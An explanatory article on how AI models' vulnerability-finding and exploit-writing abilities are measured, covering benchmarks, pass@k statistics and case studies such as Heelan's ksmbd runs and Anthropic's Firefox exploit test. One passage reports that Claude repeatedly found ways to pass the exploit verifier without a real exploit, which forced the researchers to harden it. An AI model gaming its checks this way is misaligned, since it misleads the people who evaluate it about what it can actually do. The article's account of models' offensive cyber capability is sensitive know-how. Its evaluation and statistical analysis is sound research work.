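# Comparing AI models at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities: attempts, elicitation and base rates

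## What is counted when a model finds or exploits a vulnerability

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, for example to read private data or run code on someone else's machine. Security researchers look for vulnerabilities by reading source code and by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many random inputs and watching for crashes. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do this work too. A model with command-line access can read the code, run the program, test suspected flaws and write a report.

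AI companies, universities and government institutes publish figures on how many flaws each new model finds or exploits, and some of these figures differ greatly between models. Anthropic's Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company's Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while the newer Claude Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The meaning of such a figure depends on what the testers counted as a success and what they gave the model to work with.

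### From suspicious code to a working exploit

Finding and exploiting a vulnerability involves several stages, and testers can count a success at any of them. A model first notices code that looks wrong, for example because it doesn't check the length of an input. If the model writes this up, the result is a reported flaw. The report may be wrong, because another part of the program may already block the dangerous input.

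Stronger evidence comes from a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers the flaw, usually by crashing the program. Developers can compile software with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks around memory operations and stops the program with an error report when a check fails. A computer can then confirm a PoC without human judgement. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, requires that the PoC crash the program as it was before the developers' fix (the patch) and not crash the patched version. The second condition ties the crash to the flaw that the patch removed.

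*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof of concept (PoC), such as an input that crashes the program, shows only that a bug is reproducible or reachable, not whether an attacker could do harm with it. An exploit is working code that does the harm. A model usually builds one in steps, gaining partial control of the program before it can run code of its own choosing. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides these steps into 16 capabilities in five tiers, using bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. In the lowest tier the model's input reaches the faulty code, and in the next it triggers the bug. In the middle tier the model gains some ability to read or change memory, but only inside a sandbox, an area that V8 isolates to contain bugs. In the fourth tier it gets access to memory outside the sandbox, and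 in the top tier it redirects the program and finally runs its own code.

Testers choose which tiers count as success. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), which also uses ExploitBench, reports the share of runs that reach the upper two tiers, because several public models reach the middle tier but get no further. The numbering also varies. In Lee and Brumley's numbering, tier 1 is the highest, while on Anthropic's own crash ladder, tier 1 is a basic crash and tier 5 is full control of the program's execution.

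The apparent gap between two models can depend on which tier of result is counted. Carlini and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the results on Anthropic's ladder. In the two lowest tiers, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced some 250 to 275 crashes, and Mythos Preview produced 595, a little over twice as many. In the top tier, the two older models had no successes and Mythos Preview had ten.

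A model may also succeed with a different bug from the one the testers had in mind. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) asked models to find a flaw in a codebase, produce a PoC and write a patch. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 crashed the program in 67.9% of 920 tasks. In 65.9% of tasks, it also wrote a patch that stopped its own crash and passed the project's tests, but the patch also stopped the benchmark's recorded crash in only 22.2% of tasks. The other successes were real, since a large program often contains several vulnerabilities, and Shi and colleagues accept them as valid.

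In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a model proves that its exploit has run unauthorized code by retrieving a secret string, the flag. Mythos Preview captured the flag in 226 of 898 tasks, but it used the intended vulnerability in only 157 of those 226.

### Discovery, reproduction and exploitation

Tests also differ in what they give the model. In a discovery task, it gets a whole codebase and must find a flaw without being told where to look. In a reproduction task, it gets a description of a known bug and must write a proof of concept (PoC) for it. In an exploitation task, it gets the bug itself, often with an input that triggers it, and must build the attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against conflating discovery with exploit development, because a real attacker needs both and a model may improve at one much more than at the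 other.

CyberGym gives models four levels of help, which show the difference between finding a bug and reproducing one that has already been found. At level 0 the model sees only the code. Level 1, the standard setting, adds a short description of the bug, level 2 adds a trace of the crash, and level 3 adds the patch. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, reproduced 3.5% of the bugs at level 0 and 9.4% (141 of 1,507) at level 1. Anthropic has since reported 83% at level 1 for Mythos Preview in its system card, the document published with a model's release. Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated, meaning that the best scores are too close to the practical maximum to separate strong models. But the 83% measures reproduction from a description, so we can't tell from it how many of those bugs the model would have found without one.

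The help a model gets also affects how often it succeeds at patching bugs. When Shi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a crashing input and the crash log, it wrote a good patch for 82.3% of the bugs in an earlier set of 615 tasks. When it had to find a bug and produce the crash before patching, it finished 19.2%.

ExploitGym and ExploitBench both start with a vulnerability that has already been found. ExploitGym supplies the triggering input and by default withholds the patch, while ExploitBench supplies the patch but no proof of concept. Both use N-days, which *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) defines as vulnerabilities that are already public but still present on some devices. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. A model could score well on N-days and still be poor at finding zero-days.

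### What can change along with the model

Even when testers use the same task and definition of success, the harness, the budget, the set of bugs and the number of attempts can differ between models.

The harness, or scaffold, is the prompts, tools and control software around the model. Shi and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two harnesses on the same tasks with the same limits. It completed 10.6% of them in Anthropic's Claude Code and 5.4% in OpenHands, an open-source alternative. They attribute much of the difference to OpenHands reading whole files, which uses up the model's context window.

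The token budget is the maximum amount of text a model may read and write during an attempt, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Some testers limit money, time or the number of turns instead. In Shi and colleagues' test, lifting a limit of $10 per task raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 37.9% to 62.6%. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that larger token budgets raised scores in several fields, including cybersecurity.

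The mix of bugs in a benchmark affects a model's score because some bugs are far easier than others. The two models that Wang and colleagues examined on this point did best on CyberGym tasks whose recorded PoC was shorter than ten bytes. They solved only around 10% of the tasks with PoCs longer than 100 bytes, and those tasks made up 65.7% of the benchmark.

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model to show what it can do, through the harness, hints, budget, feedback and repeated attempts. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a given test and what it could do in a better one. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), good elicitation helps testers avoid underestimating a model. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advised giving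 a model the best available scaffolding and tools, though it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

This advice is hard to reconcile with fair comparison. If every model runs in the same plain harness, a difference in scores is easier to attribute to the models, but the harness may hold one of them back. Lee and Brumley used a common harness for their main results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran code of its choosing on none of 41 bugs in that harness, and on one in OpenAI's own Codex harness.

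### One attempt and many

An attempt is one independent run of a model on one task from a fresh start. The share of single attempts that succeed is the success rate, or pass@1. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k. If a model succeeds on a task with a fixed probability p, it fails once with probability 1 − p, and it fails k independent times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. So

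pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give three programming tasks on which an early OpenAI model had success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%. The formula turns these into the following:

| One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 17% | 84.5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |

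Repeated attempts help a great deal on the hard task, compared with almost no gain on the easy one. Across all 164 tasks, the model solved 28.8% with one sample per task and 70.2% with 100 samples per task.

In practice nobody knows p. Testers record n attempts, count c successes and estimate from those. Chen and colleagues use

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those picks that contain only failures. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts and we want pass@5. There are 252 ways to pick five attempts, and 56 of them contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. Putting the measured rate of 20% into the simpler formula gives 67.2%. That shortcut is biased, and on average it comes out too low.

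The estimator needs at least k recorded attempts, so ten runs cannot give a pass@100. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that the attempts must be independent and that n should be reasonably large relative to k. In the example above, pass@9 would be exactly 100%, because any nine of the ten attempts must include a success, but ten runs are weak evidence that nine new attempts would always include one. *Don’t Pass@𝑘* reports that a Bayesian method gives more stable rankings than pass@k when there are few samples, and recommends publishing an interval that shows the uncertainty.

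When a benchmark has many tasks, the correct procedure is to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. Another error is to average the success rates first and put that average into the formula, which exaggerates the benefit of repeated attempts whenever tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves one task 20% of the time and can never solve a second. With ten attempts, pass@10 is 89.3% on the first task and zero on the second, for an average of 44.6%. Putting the average success rate of 10% into the formula gives 65.1%. With 50 attempts, the correct figure is 50%, while the one calculated from the average success rate is 99.5%.

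Real tasks differ in how likely a model is to solve them. Without a limit on cost, Claude Opus 4.5 finished 34.1% of the tasks in CyberGym-E2E. If every task had that same success rate, a second try would solve about a third of the failures. Shi and colleagues found that tasks which fail once "overwhelmingly fail again" without guidance. Even after they told the model what had gone wrong, the second try solved only about one in nine of the failures, raising the total to 41.2%.

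Readers therefore need to know k before they compare two scores. Epoch AI collected about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, and the published results include pass@1, pass@8, pass@12 and pass@16. Unequal numbers of attempts are less of a problem for pass@1. On one older benchmark, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview ten trials per challenge and three other models thirty. This makes the average for Mythos Preview less precise but does not favour any of the models. If Anthropic had counted a challenge as solved after any success, the models with thirty trials would have had an advantage.

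Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. This takes almost no effort with a sanitizer or a secret flag, but if the attempts are written reports of suspicious code, a person may have to check all k of them. Chen and colleagues measured how much a reliable check helps. A later version of their model solved 77.5% of tasks when they used tests to pick the right answer from a hundred, and 44.5% when they picked the answer in which the model had most confidence.

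### Existence, reliability and absence

Results of this kind can support three claims about a model. The weakest is that a capability exists, which a single confirmed success is enough to prove. Carlini and colleagues describe a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD that Mythos Preview found during a thousand runs. Together, the runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but they note that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. The discovery proves that the model can find flaws of this kind, but not how often it does. Dividing one success by a thousand runs would not give the right rate, because their method points different runs at different files.

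Reliability is measured by pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and estimating it takes repeated attempts at the same task. Lee and Brumley report it separately from whether a model can succeed at all. Their headline result counts a capability if any of three runs achieved it, and by that measure Mythos Preview ran code of its choosing on 18 of 41 bugs. On those 18 bugs, the median was two successful runs out of three. An attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed may care only whether any run succeeds, but one who gets a single chance needs to know how often runs succeed.

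The hardest claim to support is that a model lacks a capability, because failures can only put an upper limit on its success rate. If a model fails n times in a row, the highest success rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for large n. That limit is 63% after three failures, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. A model with a true success rate of 3% would fail every attempt in most tests of ten attempts, but would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred.

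The limit also holds only for the conditions of the test. McFadyen and colleagues note that a model may fail because it ran out of budget. In ExploitGym, where each model had one attempt per task, Wang and colleagues note that a model may also fail because it refused for safety reasons, as GPT-5.4 did 36 times, or because the bug is impossible to exploit. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 7 ExploitGym tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. The transcripts show that Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that the bug was not exploitable.

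## One Linux kernel bug and a hundred runs per model

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, published in May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan described giving three models 100 runs each at the same known flaw. Heelan had found the flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that shares files over a network. It is a use-after-free, meaning that the program releases a piece of memory, in this case the record of a logged-in user, and later uses it as if it were still valid. Heelan thought he could explain the whole bug to a colleague in ten minutes.

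The models had no tools. Each run was a single prompt with about 3,300 lines of code, a short description of ksmbd and an instruction to look for use-after-free bugs. Heelan included the function that handles a login request and every function it calls, down to three calls deep, which is a rule that a program could follow. He chose that depth because the bug required it, so the models had more help than they would get in a search for unknown flaws. The prompt also urged them to report nothing rather than a false bug. Heelan, who compared his system prompt to "saying a prayer", had not tested whether this worked.

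OpenAI's o3 found the flaw in 8 of its 100 runs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did. In another 66 runs o3 concluded that the code had no bug, and Heelan counts "the remaining 28 reports" as false positives. o3's figures add up to 102, and the original post carries no correction. Some runs may have produced more than one report, or one number may be slightly off. The share of o3's reports that were false is similar either way, at 78% with 28 false reports and 76% with 26.

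### What eight finds against three can show

Heelan reads the result as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7. With so few successes, luck could account for much of that. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a count reasonably well. For c successes in n runs, with p = c/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

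The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down near zero. It would give Sonnet 3.7 a lower limit below 0% and Sonnet 3.5 an interval of no width at all. The Wilson intervals are:

| Model | Runs that found the flaw | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 8 of 100 | 4.1% to 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3 of 100 | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.7% |

The earlier formula for a run of failures gives a one-sided upper limit of 3.0% for Sonnet 3.5. Its true success rate could therefore be close to the 3% measured for Sonnet 3.7, even though it failed all 100 runs.

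Overlapping intervals don't settle whether two models differ. Fisher's exact test compares the counts directly. Suppose o3 and Sonnet 3.7 were equally good at this task. Together they had 11 successes in 200 runs, and the chance that exactly x of those fell among o3's runs would be

C(100, x) × C(100, 11 − x) / C(200, 11)

Adding this up for x = 8, 9, 10 and 11 gives 10.7%. An equally lopsided split in favour of Sonnet 3.7 is just as likely, so the p-value, which counts both, is 21%. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 5%, and o3 would have needed 11 finds against Sonnet 3.7's three to reach that. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio of o3's rate to Sonnet 3.7's runs from 0.7 to almost 10, so the data are consistent with o3 being anything from slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 to nearly ten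 times as good.

The comparison between o3 and Sonnet 3.5 is firmer. Eight successes against zero gives a p-value of 0.7%, which is good evidence that o3 was better on this bug. For the two Claude models, three against zero gives a p-value of 25%, so Heelan's runs don't establish a difference between them.

How many runs would have been enough? That depends on the size of the difference and on the test's power, the chance that it detects a difference that really exists. For true rates p₁ and p₂, a significance level of 5% and 80% power, the standard approximation for the number of runs per model is

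n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 8% and 3%, this comes to about 320 runs per model, and Fisher's test needs rather more. With Heelan's 100 runs per model, Fisher's test would detect this difference less than a quarter of the time. Extra runs would also only make the comparison more precise for this bug and this prompt, without showing which model is better at finding use-after-free bugs in general.

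### More code and a new flaw

Heelan then gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's command handlers, about 12,000 lines, and ran it another 100 times. It found the known flaw once, compared with eight times in the first 100 runs. The difference has a p-value of 0.035, which is some evidence that the extra code made the task harder, though the interval for the 1% rate runs from 0.2% to 5.4%.

Among the other reports from those runs, Heelan noticed a similar flaw that he had not known about. It involves the same user record, which the program releases when a user logs off even though a second connection may still be using it. This was a real zero-day, but Heelan does not say how many of the hundred runs reported it, so we can't calculate a success rate. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in a blog post with the same title that o3 found the new flaw in 1 of 100 runs, but Heelan gives that figure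 for the known flaw.

A reader commented on the post that the new flaw was so similar to the old one that its discovery was unsurprising. The prompt had asked for use-after-free bugs in a part of the kernel where Heelan already knew of one. Heelan replied that he thought of the models as something like fuzzing, where one samples many outputs and discards most of them. He argued that with a way to check the results, it wouldn't matter if 99% of them were nonsense.

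He had no such mechanism here, so he had to read the reports. He put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50, and the effort of reading affected what he learned from the results. When he went back to the reports on the known flaw, he saw that some described a weakness in his own proposed fix. He had missed it, and doubted that he would have read every report closely enough to notice it at the time.

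### How repeated attempts shrink the gap

Suppose that the true rates really were 8% for o3 and 3% for Sonnet 3.7. The formula for pass@k then gives these chances of at least one success:

| Attempts | Model with an 8% rate | Model with a 3% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 3% |
| 10 | 57% | 26% |
| 20 | 81% | 46% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 95% |

On a single attempt, the better model is 2.7 times as likely to succeed as the other, but after a hundred attempts the two are almost equally likely to have succeeded at least once. The gap grows from 5 percentage points at one attempt to about 35 at twenty, then falls back to 5 at a hundred. A tester could report a large difference or hardly any by choosing k, the number of attempts.

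A model with success rate p needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) attempts, rounded up, for a 95% chance of at least one success. That is 36 attempts at a success rate of 8% and 99 at 3%. If a run costs the same for both models and someone can recognise the right answer, reaching that chance of finding this bug costs a little under three times as much with the weaker model.

All this applies to a single task that both models can solve. A model with a success rate of zero will fail however often it tries, and we can't tell from a hundred failures whether its rate is zero. If Sonnet 3.5 had a true rate of 3%, another hundred runs would very probably include a success, but at 0.1% the chance would be only about 10%. A model's rate may also be zero under the test's conditions but not under others, since some tasks become solvable with a larger token budget.

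When a model is tested on many bugs, the ones it almost never solves limit how much repeated attempts can help. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max the patches for 100 exploitable Linux kernel bugs and asked it to write a PoC for each. The model could browse the code, run the kernel in a virtual machine and use a debugger. It reproduced 56 of the bugs in the first round and 52 in the second, and it reproduced 63 at least once. If every bug had the same 54% success rate, the model would have reproduced 79 of them in two rounds and 90 in three.

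Pu and colleagues then reran only the 37 flaws on which both earlier attempts had failed. The third round added one success, and further repetition added none. Just one further round of 36 failures is enough to put an upper limit of about 8% on the average success rate for those flaws. Dozens more attempts could still succeed on a few of them, but the total number of successes rose much more slowly than the average success rate across all the flaws would suggest.

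The type of bug clearly affected the results. In the first round the model reproduced 49 of the 76 flaws that didn't depend on timing but only 7 of the 24 that did, because those required two operations to overlap in a particular way. Use-after-free bugs and the closely related double-free bugs, where a program releases the same memory twice, were also harder to reproduce than reads and writes outside an array's limits, even after Pu and colleagues allowed for timing. Heelan's new flaw combines both difficulties because it is a use-after-free that depends on timing.

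### The same flaw in a different harness

Later in the summer of 2025, a pseudonymous developer, noperator, returned to the flaw that Heelan had used as his benchmark and found it in ten out of ten runs (*slice*). These runs used OpenAI's newer GPT-5 and also quite a different harness. CodeQL, a conventional program that searches code for patterns, first scanned all 26,400 lines of ksmbd and flagged 1,722 places where the code might use memory after releasing it. Limiting the search to three calls deep left 217. The smaller GPT-5 mini checked each of these, and GPT-5 then studied the nine or so that remained. A run cost $3.35 on average.

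Ten successes in ten runs put a lower limit of 74% on the success rate, so chance cannot explain the difference from o3's 8%. We can't tell how much of that difference came from the model. Each run also made about 226 separate calls to a model, whereas each of Heelan's made one, and noperator wrote the CodeQL search knowing which bug it had to catch. The ten finds show that the method can consistently rediscover a known flaw, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would do on code where nobody knows the answer. One of the ten runs reported a second possible flaw, which noperator had not yet checked.

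### Four hundred runs against one target

A hundred runs per model are much more informative when success is common. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against a deliberately weak server. It had three weaknesses: a web shop open to database attacks, a remote login with a guessable password, and a file server that let anyone read a list of credentials. The models had to exploit known kinds of weakness, not discover a new bug. The prompt described an authorised security test, named suitable tools and set out the order of the stages. For up to 25 turns, a control program ran the model's commands, returned the output, and told the model to move on if it got stuck.

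| Model | Runs that exploited all three services | 95% interval | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 of 100 | 77% to 91% | gave up early (8 runs) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 100 | 51% to 70% | server outage at Anthropic (39 runs) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 of 100 | 46% to 65% | ran out of turns (23 runs) |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 of 100 | 18% to 34% | declared the job finished too soon (52 runs) |

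The difference between 85% and 25% is far too large to be due to chance. But if its runs were independent, the weakest model would have a 94% chance of at least one complete success in ten attempts. An attacker who can keep trying would therefore do almost as well with any of the four models on this target.

Claude's result is harder to interpret because Anthropic's overloaded servers rejected 91 of its 1,135 calls, and the control program recorded these errors as refusals. An early draft of the study reported that Claude refused in 42% of runs. Erdem later read the logs, found no refusals by the model and withdrew the figure. The errors affected 42 runs, three of which still succeeded. The other 58 runs all succeeded, which gives an interval of 94% to 100% for the success rate. Claude's success rate on those runs was higher than Gemini's.

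Claude's 61% counts every run cut short by an outage as a failure, so it is a poor estimate of what the model could do. It fairly estimates how often Claude and Anthropic's servers together finished the job that night. Erdem argues that the outages do not bias the figure because they had nothing to do with the model's behaviour, but an outage still lowers the figure if it stops a run that would have succeeded.

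Other settings also differed. Erdem meant to run every model at a temperature of 0.3 (temperature controls how random a model's choices are), but Claude ran at 1.0 because the program never passed the setting to Anthropic. The three commercial models saw only about the last five exchanges, while qwen2.5-coder kept the whole conversation. This may explain why qwen2.5-coder reused passwords from the file server in 57% of runs and Claude and Gemini never did, although GPT-4o-mini reused them in 49% of runs with a memory as short as theirs. Claude and qwen2.5-coder attacked one virtual machine, and the other two models attacked a second with the same configuration. A scanning tool also kept its results between runs, so 398 of the 400 runs did not start completely fresh. According to Erdem, this saved time without changing the number of turns.

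With four models and many measurements, some differences will look significant by chance. When no real differences exist, twenty tests will produce one p-value below 5% on average. Erdem therefore applied the Holm correction to 37 comparisons. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 37, the next by 36 and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than an earlier one to match it. Claude listed the file server's contents in 61% of runs and qwen2.5-coder in 79%, a difference with a p-value of 0.9% before the correction and 5.2% after it. The correction doesn't account for the outages, which lowered Claude's figure in this comparison too.

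Erdem recommends at least 30 runs per model on each target, and says that earlier studies typically had between one and ten. With 30 runs per model, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between success rates of 50% and 19%. That is far too few runs for a bug like Heelan's, because a model with a 3% success rate has a 40% chance of failing all 30.

### Newer models on kernel code

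Some models from 2026 still often fail to identify kernel flaws just by reading the code. In *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection*, Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 Linux kernel flaws published in June 2026, telling them which files to inspect. Each model worked in Claude Code with 37 sets of written instructions, or skills, making 3,700 runs per model. A run counted as fully correct only if the model named the right function, statement and type of flaw. DeepSeek-V4-Pro managed this in 20.2% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 12.8%, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 5.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 5.5%. For use-after-free bugs, the four models averaged 11.6%.

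That is close to o3's 8%, but the two tests are too different for the results to show whether models have improved. Heelan gave o3 only the relevant code and told it the type of bug, while Xue and colleagues gave models whole files and set a stricter standard. Xue and colleagues also did not test the strongest models available in 2026.

The 3,700 runs cover only 100 flaws, so they are less informative than 3,700 independent runs would be. Treating them as independent would give Sonnet 5 a margin of error of about one percentage point. In the extreme case where each flaw was always found or never found, the margin would be more than six points. Xue and colleagues later tested the five best skills on 100 other flaws, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro no longer led, scoring 8.0% to Sonnet 5's 8.6%. After they improved the skills by having another model study past failures, Sonnet 5 rose to 18.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro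 to 13.4%.

Models with a debugger and a large token budget can find many new kernel flaws without being told where to look. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models compiled parts of the Windows kernel without the source code. For each of twelve targets, a model could write up to three million tokens and had to back every report with a proof of concept that crashed the system. An automated judge replayed the crashes and removed duplicates. The four closed-weight models, which are not available for download, each found between 25 and 116 distinct bugs, and the three open-weight models each found between 13 and 19. Across all the experiments, the models found 146 flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one they had examined.

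Each model's count comes from one long run per target, so it doesn't show how much a second run would change the result. The total of 146 also includes flaws from further runs, some of which tested other analysis tools. In the comparison of the seven models, Kim and colleagues report 110 discoveries of previously unknown flaws, counting a flaw once for each model that found it. In 77 of those cases, at least one other model had inspected the same function by the same point in its token budget but never reported a distinct bug there.

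## Two successes against 181: the Firefox exploit test

Claude Opus 4.6's two Firefox exploits and Claude Mythos Preview's 181 come from two versions of the same test. Anthropic ran the first version in early 2026, just after Opus 4.6 had found 22 new vulnerabilities in Firefox, to see whether the model could also exploit flaws. Mythos Preview later found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

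In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe giving Opus 4.6 the flaws it had found and asking it to write exploits. They spent about $4,000 running the test several hundred times from different starting points, and the model succeeded twice. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of runs at about 350 and explains that the researchers varied the hints, pointing the model to different pieces of code to give it the best chance.

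That comes to about $11 a run and $2,000 per exploit. With only two successes, both the success rate and the cost are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the success rate is 0.2% to 2.1%, so an exploit could cost anywhere from about $550 to $7,300. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that finding these bugs was about ten times cheaper than exploiting them.

The target was a JavaScript shell, a small program that runs Firefox's JavaScript engine on its own, and it was easier to attack than the full browser. Firefox runs the process that handles a web page inside a sandbox, so an attacker who takes over that process usually needs another flaw to escape. The test had no sandbox, and neither of the two exploits would have worked against an ordinary Firefox user.

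The same is true of Mythos Preview's 181 exploits, as Carlini and colleagues note. They also describe a separate case in which Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities in a web browser and escaped its sandboxes, but that single success doesn't show how often the model succeeds at this harder task.

Ben Asher and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other Claude models, including Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and none of them succeeded. They call Opus 4.6 the first model they have seen write a browser exploit with minimal help. The results don't show that Opus 4.6 was better at the task than any one of the other five. If each model had 350 runs, the difference between two successes and none has a p-value of 0.5.

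### Stopping the model from cheating

A verifier program tested whether each exploit worked by running it in a freshly downloaded copy of the JavaScript shell, so the model could not pass by altering its own copy. To pass, the exploit had to read a secret file on the verifier's computer and copy it to a set location, which the shell is designed to prevent.

The researchers had to harden the verifier several times because Claude kept finding ways to pass without a real exploit. They don't describe these tricks, but they analyzed one successful exploit by hand, partly to confirm that it was real.

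False passes matter most when real successes are rare. If the verifier had wrongly passed 1% of failed runs, it would have added three or four false successes to the two real ones in the first test, but fewer than one in a test with 181 successes and 69 failures.

ExploitBench runs each exploit again with the program's memory laid out differently, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address fails. In its ExploitGym tests, Anthropic used an AI judge to check whether each exploit had used the intended bug. The judge was always the same model that had written the exploit, so it could repeat its own mistake about how the exploit worked.

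Graders can also reject real successes. Anthropic found that its grader for Cybench, an older benchmark taken from hacking competitions, had marked some correct answers as wrong, so its corrected scores may differ from those it published earlier.

### From an experiment to a benchmark

After Mozilla released Firefox 148, which fixed the flaws, Anthropic turned the experiment into a benchmark. In each trial, the model receives crashes that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories. The prompt names one category as a starting point, but the model can look through the others and choose which crash to try to exploit. Anthropic runs five trials for each category, 250 in total.

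A trial scores 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control and 1 for a full exploit. Partial control means the model can influence the crash by choosing some of the values the processor is working with. A full exploit runs the model's own code and copies the secret file. The first test had no half mark because its verifier could only pass or fail an exploit.

Anthropic published Mythos Preview's success rates in charts. *Firefox 147*, an unofficial summary of the system card, gives the values as 72.4% for full exploits and 84.0% for at least partial control. Carlini and colleagues report 181 full exploits and 29 further cases of partial control. Out of 250 trials, 181 is 72.4% and the combined 210 is 84.0%, so the counts and percentages describe the same trials.

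For Opus 4.6, the summary reports full exploits in 0.8% of trials (2 of 250) and at least partial control in 15.2% (38 of 250). These figures can't come from the first test, which gave no partial credit and where two successes in about 350 runs would be 0.6%. Anthropic almost certainly ran Opus 4.6 again, though it does not say so explicitly, and the model happened to succeed twice in each test.

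Carlini and colleagues took the figure of two successes from the first test, but the benchmark shows almost the same gap when all the models are tested under one procedure, so the change in procedure does not explain it. Anthropic ran the models at default settings with extended reasoning turned off, though the models had a tool for thinking between steps. Anthropic doesn't report a token budget or the cost of a trial.

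Chance doesn't explain the gap either. The 95% interval for the success rate is 67% to 78% for Mythos Preview and 0.2% to 2.9% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's measured rate was about 90 times as high, but because Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice, the true ratio could be from about 23 to 360. At the measured rates, Mythos Preview would need three attempts to have at least a 95% chance of producing an exploit, and Opus 4.6 would need 373.

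### Two bugs behind almost every success

When Anthropic examined the successful trials, it found that almost all of them used the same two bugs, even when the model had started from a different category. It then ran the test again without the crashes from those bugs. The unofficial summary gives these results for the two versions:

| Model | Full exploit, all bugs | At least partial control, all bugs | Full exploit, without the two bugs | At least partial control, without the two bugs |
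|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | 0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |

If the second version also had 250 trials, which would fit all of these percentages, Mythos Preview's full exploits fell from 181 to 11 without the two bugs. It still got at least partial control in 213 trials, compared with 210 before, so it could make progress with other bugs but rarely turned that progress into a full exploit. The share of trials with at least partial control that ended in a full exploit fell from 86% to 5%, about the same as for Opus 4.6 on the original version.

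Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two bugs. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects the model had identified them as the most promising but couldn't exploit them. Without them, it explored the other crashes more thoroughly.

The change also reversed the order of the two older models. In the original version, Opus 4.6 reached at least partial control in 38 trials and Sonnet 4.6 in 11. Without the two bugs, Opus 4.6 did so in 19 trials and Sonnet 4.6 in 30. The second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but Opus 4.6's clear lead in the original version depended on the two bugs.

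Comparing Mythos Preview's 11 full exploits with Sonnet 4.6's two gives a p-value of about 2%. Like the intervals above, this calculation assumes that the trials are independent.

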